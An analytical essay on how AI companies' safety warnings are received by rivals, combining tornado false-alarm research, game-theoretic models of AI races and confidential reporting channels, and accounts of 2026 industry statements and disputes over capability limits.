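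An AI company could report a series of real software flaws and then use the trust it had earned to call for a pause that protected its lead. Nothing in the record shows that any company has done this, and competitors usually share some interests, because an accident at one lab can hurt them all. Still, a rival should check whether the company's earlier warnings were true when a false one would have benefited it. An engineer would soon have exposed an invented flaw, so an honest report of a real one is weak evidence of how the company would behave when nobody could check.

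### What false alarms do to listeners

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, where about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are followed by no tornado. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States with higher and lower false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other influences on casualties, it found that where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more. This is probably because people who have heard too many false alarms are slower to take shelter, though the researchers did not observe what people did.

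A later study casts doubt on that explanation. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took protective action. Many residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The casualty figures probably deserve more weight, because death counts are more reliable than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but the effect may not work the way Simmons and Sutter supposed.

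AI developers might react more strongly than either group. Sheltering from a tornado takes less than an hour, but delaying a model can take months, so a developer has more reason to look for an excuse to ignore a warning. Developers also remember each other's failed warnings, and people were still citing GPT-2 against Anthropic seven years later. A company could reduce the damage by publishing how accurate its past warnings were, including the ones that were wrong. OpenAI did something close to this in 2019, when it promised a review in advance and then reported that it had found little misuse.

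## If the warning is believed, will the rival slow down?

A rival may fully believe a warning from a company with a good record and speed up anyway. Ding modelled how this could happen. Dangerous abilities are more common in advanced AI models, so proof of a danger is also some evidence that the company that issued the warning is ahead. That gives a rival that fears falling behind a reason to hurry.

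### How a true warning can speed up a rival

Ding's model has two companies. One tests its own AI and, if it finds proof of a danger, decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching software. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. The company cannot fake the proof, which includes no direct information about the company's progress.

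In the numerical example, 200 of every 1,000 companies that run the tests find a danger. Of those 200, 140 are *advanced*, meaning they have reached a milestone the rival could still match if it hurried. Of the 800 that find nothing, only 80 are advanced.

Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the warner is advanced and nothing if it is not (the units are arbitrary). It also carries a penalty of 3, which rises to 6 once the rival knows the danger is real, because rushing then looks riskier. After a warning, the rival therefore gains by speeding up only if the chance that the warner is advanced is above 60 percent. If all 200 companies published, that chance would be 70 percent, and the rival would speed up every time.

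The companies can foresee this. Publishing is worth 4 to each of them, before the cost of preparing the evidence, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced company loses 3 because it has a valuable lead, and any other company loses 1. If *x* is the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning, the share of each group that publishes is

$$\text{advanced: } \frac{4 - 3x}{12} \qquad\qquad \text{other: } \frac{4 - x}{12}$$

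If the rival always sped up after a warning, only 8 percent of the advanced companies would publish, compared with 25 percent of the others. Advanced companies would then issue 44 percent of warnings, too few to make speeding up worthwhile. If the rival never sped up, a third of each group would publish, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced companies, and the rival would miss good opportunities to speed up. The two sides settle in between, with the rival speeding up after 61 percent of warnings. At that rate, 18 percent of the advanced companies and 28 percent of the others publish, and exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced companies. A company whose evidence costs 3 to prepare will publish it only if the company is not advanced.

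Suppose a government rewards companies for publishing, which raises the return from 4 to 7. More companies publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning. Up to a return of 6.6, the share of warnings from advanced companies stays at 60 percent. An official who checked only the warnings' accuracy and their senders would see no change while the race sped up.

A confidential channel works much better. Suppose a company can also report to defenders without the rival knowing, though the report reaches fewer of them and so is worth 0.25 less to the company. If the rival sped up after more than one in twelve public warnings, every advanced company would accept that loss and report confidentially to avoid being chased. Only companies that aren't advanced would still warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. So the rival speeds up after only one in twelve public warnings,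 or 8 percent.

| | No outside reward (return 0.75) | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that report | 3% | 18% | 33% | 31%, a third of them confidentially |
| Other companies that report | 5% | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 11% | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the probability of an accident (percentage points) | −0.020 | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

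The last row compares each case with a world without warnings. The changes are small because most companies find no danger, and most that find one stay silent.

The same figures are a reason for caution about making publication compulsory. In the example, a published warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. If a law forced all 200 companies to publish, the rival would speed up every time, and the overall probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead required confidential reports that each cut the risk by only 2 points, the overall probability would fall by 0.4 points, as long as nothing leaked.

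### When a warning still reduces the risk

Ding found a condition under which voluntary warnings must reduce the risk of an accident, even though some of them speed up the rival. A company will publish only if

$$L(m - dx) \ge k + Jx - s$$

Here *L* is what the company would lose in an accident, *m* is how much defenders reduce the probability of one, and *d* is how much a faster rival increases it. On the right-hand side, *k* is the cost of the evidence, *J* is the business the company loses if the rival speeds up, and *s* is any reward for publishing other than a lower risk of an accident. If *s* is zero, the right-hand side is positive, so *m* must be greater than *dx*. A company with no such reward will therefore back a warning with evidence only when it expects the warning to prevent more harm than it causes.

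Publicity counts as an outside reward. In the example, 3.25 of the return of 4 comes from such rewards and only 0.75 from the lower risk of an accident. A more serious version of Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" is therefore that even a completely true warning may leave the world less safe if the company profits from the attention. The guarantee also covers only the losses that the company would bear, so a warning might protect its customers while the faster race endangers people to whom neither company owes anything.

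The result depends on several assumptions. The rival must be able to catch up, because a hopeless gap would discourage it. Advanced companies must find dangers more often than others and lose more if the rival speeds up. The danger also must not deter the rival too much. In this example, the rival would never speed up if confirming the danger added 4 to the cost of speeding up instead of 3.

The rival in Ding's model also cannot slow down, so a warning can at best leave its plans unchanged. The model can show that a warning might backfire, but not how often one would succeed.

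The evidence from 2026 is thin. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, but it was already finalising a comparable model that day, and Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic affected OpenAI's schedule. Anthropic had also published benchmark results with its warning, so rivals could learn about its progress directly. In Ding's clearer example, which does not involve safety, OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The lab reacted quickly to a hint that it was behind, but the work carried none of the risk that might have made it hesitate.

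### What other models of the race predict

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether a race between countries to build a dangerous military technology is safer when each country knows how capable the other is. Each country chooses how much performance to give up for safety, and if the winner has been careless, a disaster may hurt everyone.

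In this model, the answer depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the countries' enmity (how much a country loses if the other wins), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and one that is only 0.09 ahead accepts 90 percent. Learning that a race is close can therefore be very dangerous. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and public knowledge of where each country stands makes the race safer on average, partly because countries that find they are far apart compete less.

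The leading American AI companies are only months apart, so a warning that reveals how close they are could prompt a rival to speed up. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other without either driving the other out, though, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. But a company that expects AI to start designing its own successors may think the next lead will be decisive.

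Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to discourage the Americans. The Americans built missiles faster instead, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviets had proved the boast. However, the Soviets did prove in October 1957 that they could launch a satellite, and the Americans sped up then too. Under the theory, the two cases differ because one gap was large and the other small. Since the gaps were classified after the events, these examples hardly test the theory.

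In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can each develop at any speed, from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any time, an option that Ding's rival lacks. Safety research advances more slowly than a company developing at full speed, and once the leading company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

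Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as they do when racing. If both slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 10 percent a year without risk. Both would therefore do better by slowing down if racing carried a risk of disaster of more than about 10 percent a year. They might still race, because at intermediate levels of risk each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high levels of risk. A warning that both companies believed could move their estimate of the risk from one range into the next, which could change what they do even if they cared only about profit.

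Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a company can hide new abilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking an agreement to hold back becomes more tempting and the companies are less likely to trust each other. In Ding's model, the rival speeds up because it has learned too much about the warner's progress. The results differ mainly because Ding's rival makes one decision after one hint, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep watching and responding to each other. Ding also draws a contrast with *The simple game theory of AI race*, by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026). There, as in the other two models, outside circumstances determine how much the competitors can see of each other, but Ding lets the company that holds the evidence decide.

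In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, labs slow to the pace they would have agreed on, because none can get ahead. This fits with Ding's result, because a hint tells a rival that it is behind without helping it catch up, while full publication removes the lead. Real companies that did this would give up their trade secrets and might arm criminals. In the same model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in an estimated 18 months, compared with 69 months under a shared cap on research spending.

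A rival that believes the warning may still not slow down if there are many competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. A rival might also slow down for reasons other than caution. In a model by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, some firms delay releasing a product to learn from the mistakes of the first firm to release one.

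### Telling defenders without telling rivals

The best-known confidential channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share safety information voluntarily. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities include those that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or let a model act on its own.

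Outsiders know little about how companies use the agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full text is not public, so readers cannot tell whether or how members enforce it. In April 2026 the Forum attracted attention for a more commercial use. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models. Such copying is also a security problem, but the three companies could have cooperated on it without any concern for public safety.

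Ding's channel reaches defenders but not the rival, whereas the Forum's members are one another's rivals. A company that reports a new dangerous ability to the Forum therefore gives its competitors the very information that might make them hurry. A jailbreak reveals much less about who is ahead, so one would expect companies to share jailbreaks freely but be reluctant to share discoveries about their newest models. The published examples fit that expectation but are too few to confirm it.

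Private reports to software makers, like those from Google's Project Zero, come closer to what Ding has in mind. So do private briefings for government agencies, which the Frontier Model Forum discusses in a May 2026 brief. A developer might tell officials about a new ability or early results from its own attempts to break a model's safeguards. The Forum also calls for clearer rules and protections for companies that share such information. Private briefings carry risk, as Anthropic discovered when the government acted on Amazon's report about Fable.

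### What rivals did in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

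The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Most of them could therefore sign without giving up much. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so at least one company was comfortable with it. The signature of Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, is better evidence of real concern, because Zuckerberg was attacking the other labs' account of the danger that same summer.

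Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But *Racing to Ruin* (2026) quotes a leader of Google DeepMind who was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, though he added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

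The example below lists one company's gains from each outcome and shows why the difference matters. In the last column, the company believes a warning that racing by either side creates a danger that reduces its gain by 2.

| Outcome | Before it believes the warning | After it believes the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pause | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 5 | 3 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 1 | −1 |
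| Both companies race | 2 | 0 |

Before the company believes the warning, it gains by racing whatever its rival does, and a reliable promise from the rival to pause would only make racing more attractive. Once it believes the warning, it would rather pause if the rival pauses but still race if the rival races, so its decision depends on how much it trusts the rival. With these numbers, it should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

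This helps explain the July statement's request. Nolan reports that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Verification would greatly help companies that would pause if they could see the others pausing, though it would do little for those that wanted to race regardless. *Racing to Ruin* predicts that without verification there will be a war of attrition, in which each company keeps going in the hope that its rival will give up first.

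In September, OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and other companies, ABC News reported. A company that regarded its rivals' warnings purely as marketing would have had little reason to start such talks, although this is OpenAI's own account and talks don't commit any company to a pause. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

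No company is known to have slowed its research in 2026 because a competitor's warning persuaded it. In the clearest slowdown of the year, OpenAI paused training after an accident of its own, the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had been warning about dangerous cyber abilities since April, but Altman said that the break-in forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

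### Agreeing about the danger and disputing the remedy

A company can accept a rival's concern and still reject its plan. On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on capability, and Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. Both companies wanted a way to pace AI development, but Kaplan objected that labs could not compare their perplexity scores and that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning.

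A limit like this could also burden companies unequally. If two developers are equally capable, but one owes its success to excellent pretraining and the other to reinforcement learning, the first is already close to the limit and must soon stop improving its pretraining, while the second is far from it and can go on improving both. Each would have a commercial reason to argue for the measure that suited it, and might find good technical arguments for it.

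Kaplan's motives therefore can't settle whether he is right, but they matter for predicting whether Anthropic would sign an improved version.

One way to test whether a critic's objections are principled is to fix what he complained about. OpenAI could offer to have an outside evaluator score every lab's models on the same hidden text and to add a limit on reinforcement learning, which would answer both of Kaplan's objections. A principled critic should then accept the plan or explain what is still wrong with it, while a self-serving one will keep finding new faults as long as the plan would take away his company's advantage. A single new objection proves little, since a revised plan can have new flaws, but a long series of them would be suspicious.

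The critic's alternative is also revealing. If Anthropic proposed its own capability index as the yardstick, OpenAI could fairly complain that a competitor would control the measurement. Anthropic's alternative would be much easier to trust if someone else did the measuring and it restricted Anthropic at least as soon as OpenAI. OpenAI's proposal should face the same test, and would be more convincing if OpenAI still supported the limit when its own next model was the first to reach it.

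So far, Kaplan's reply looks more principled than self-serving. He made specific claims that a rival could check, published Anthropic's own scores on the measure he was criticising, and offered to collaborate. The scores give competitors at least a rough idea of how close Anthropic would be to a limit, and a company that only wanted to escape a limit would probably have kept them private. Anthropic had also just delayed its next pretraining run, so it was willing to accept some restraint on pretraining. However, it had chosen the length of that delay and could end it at any time, and a shared limit would take that choice away.
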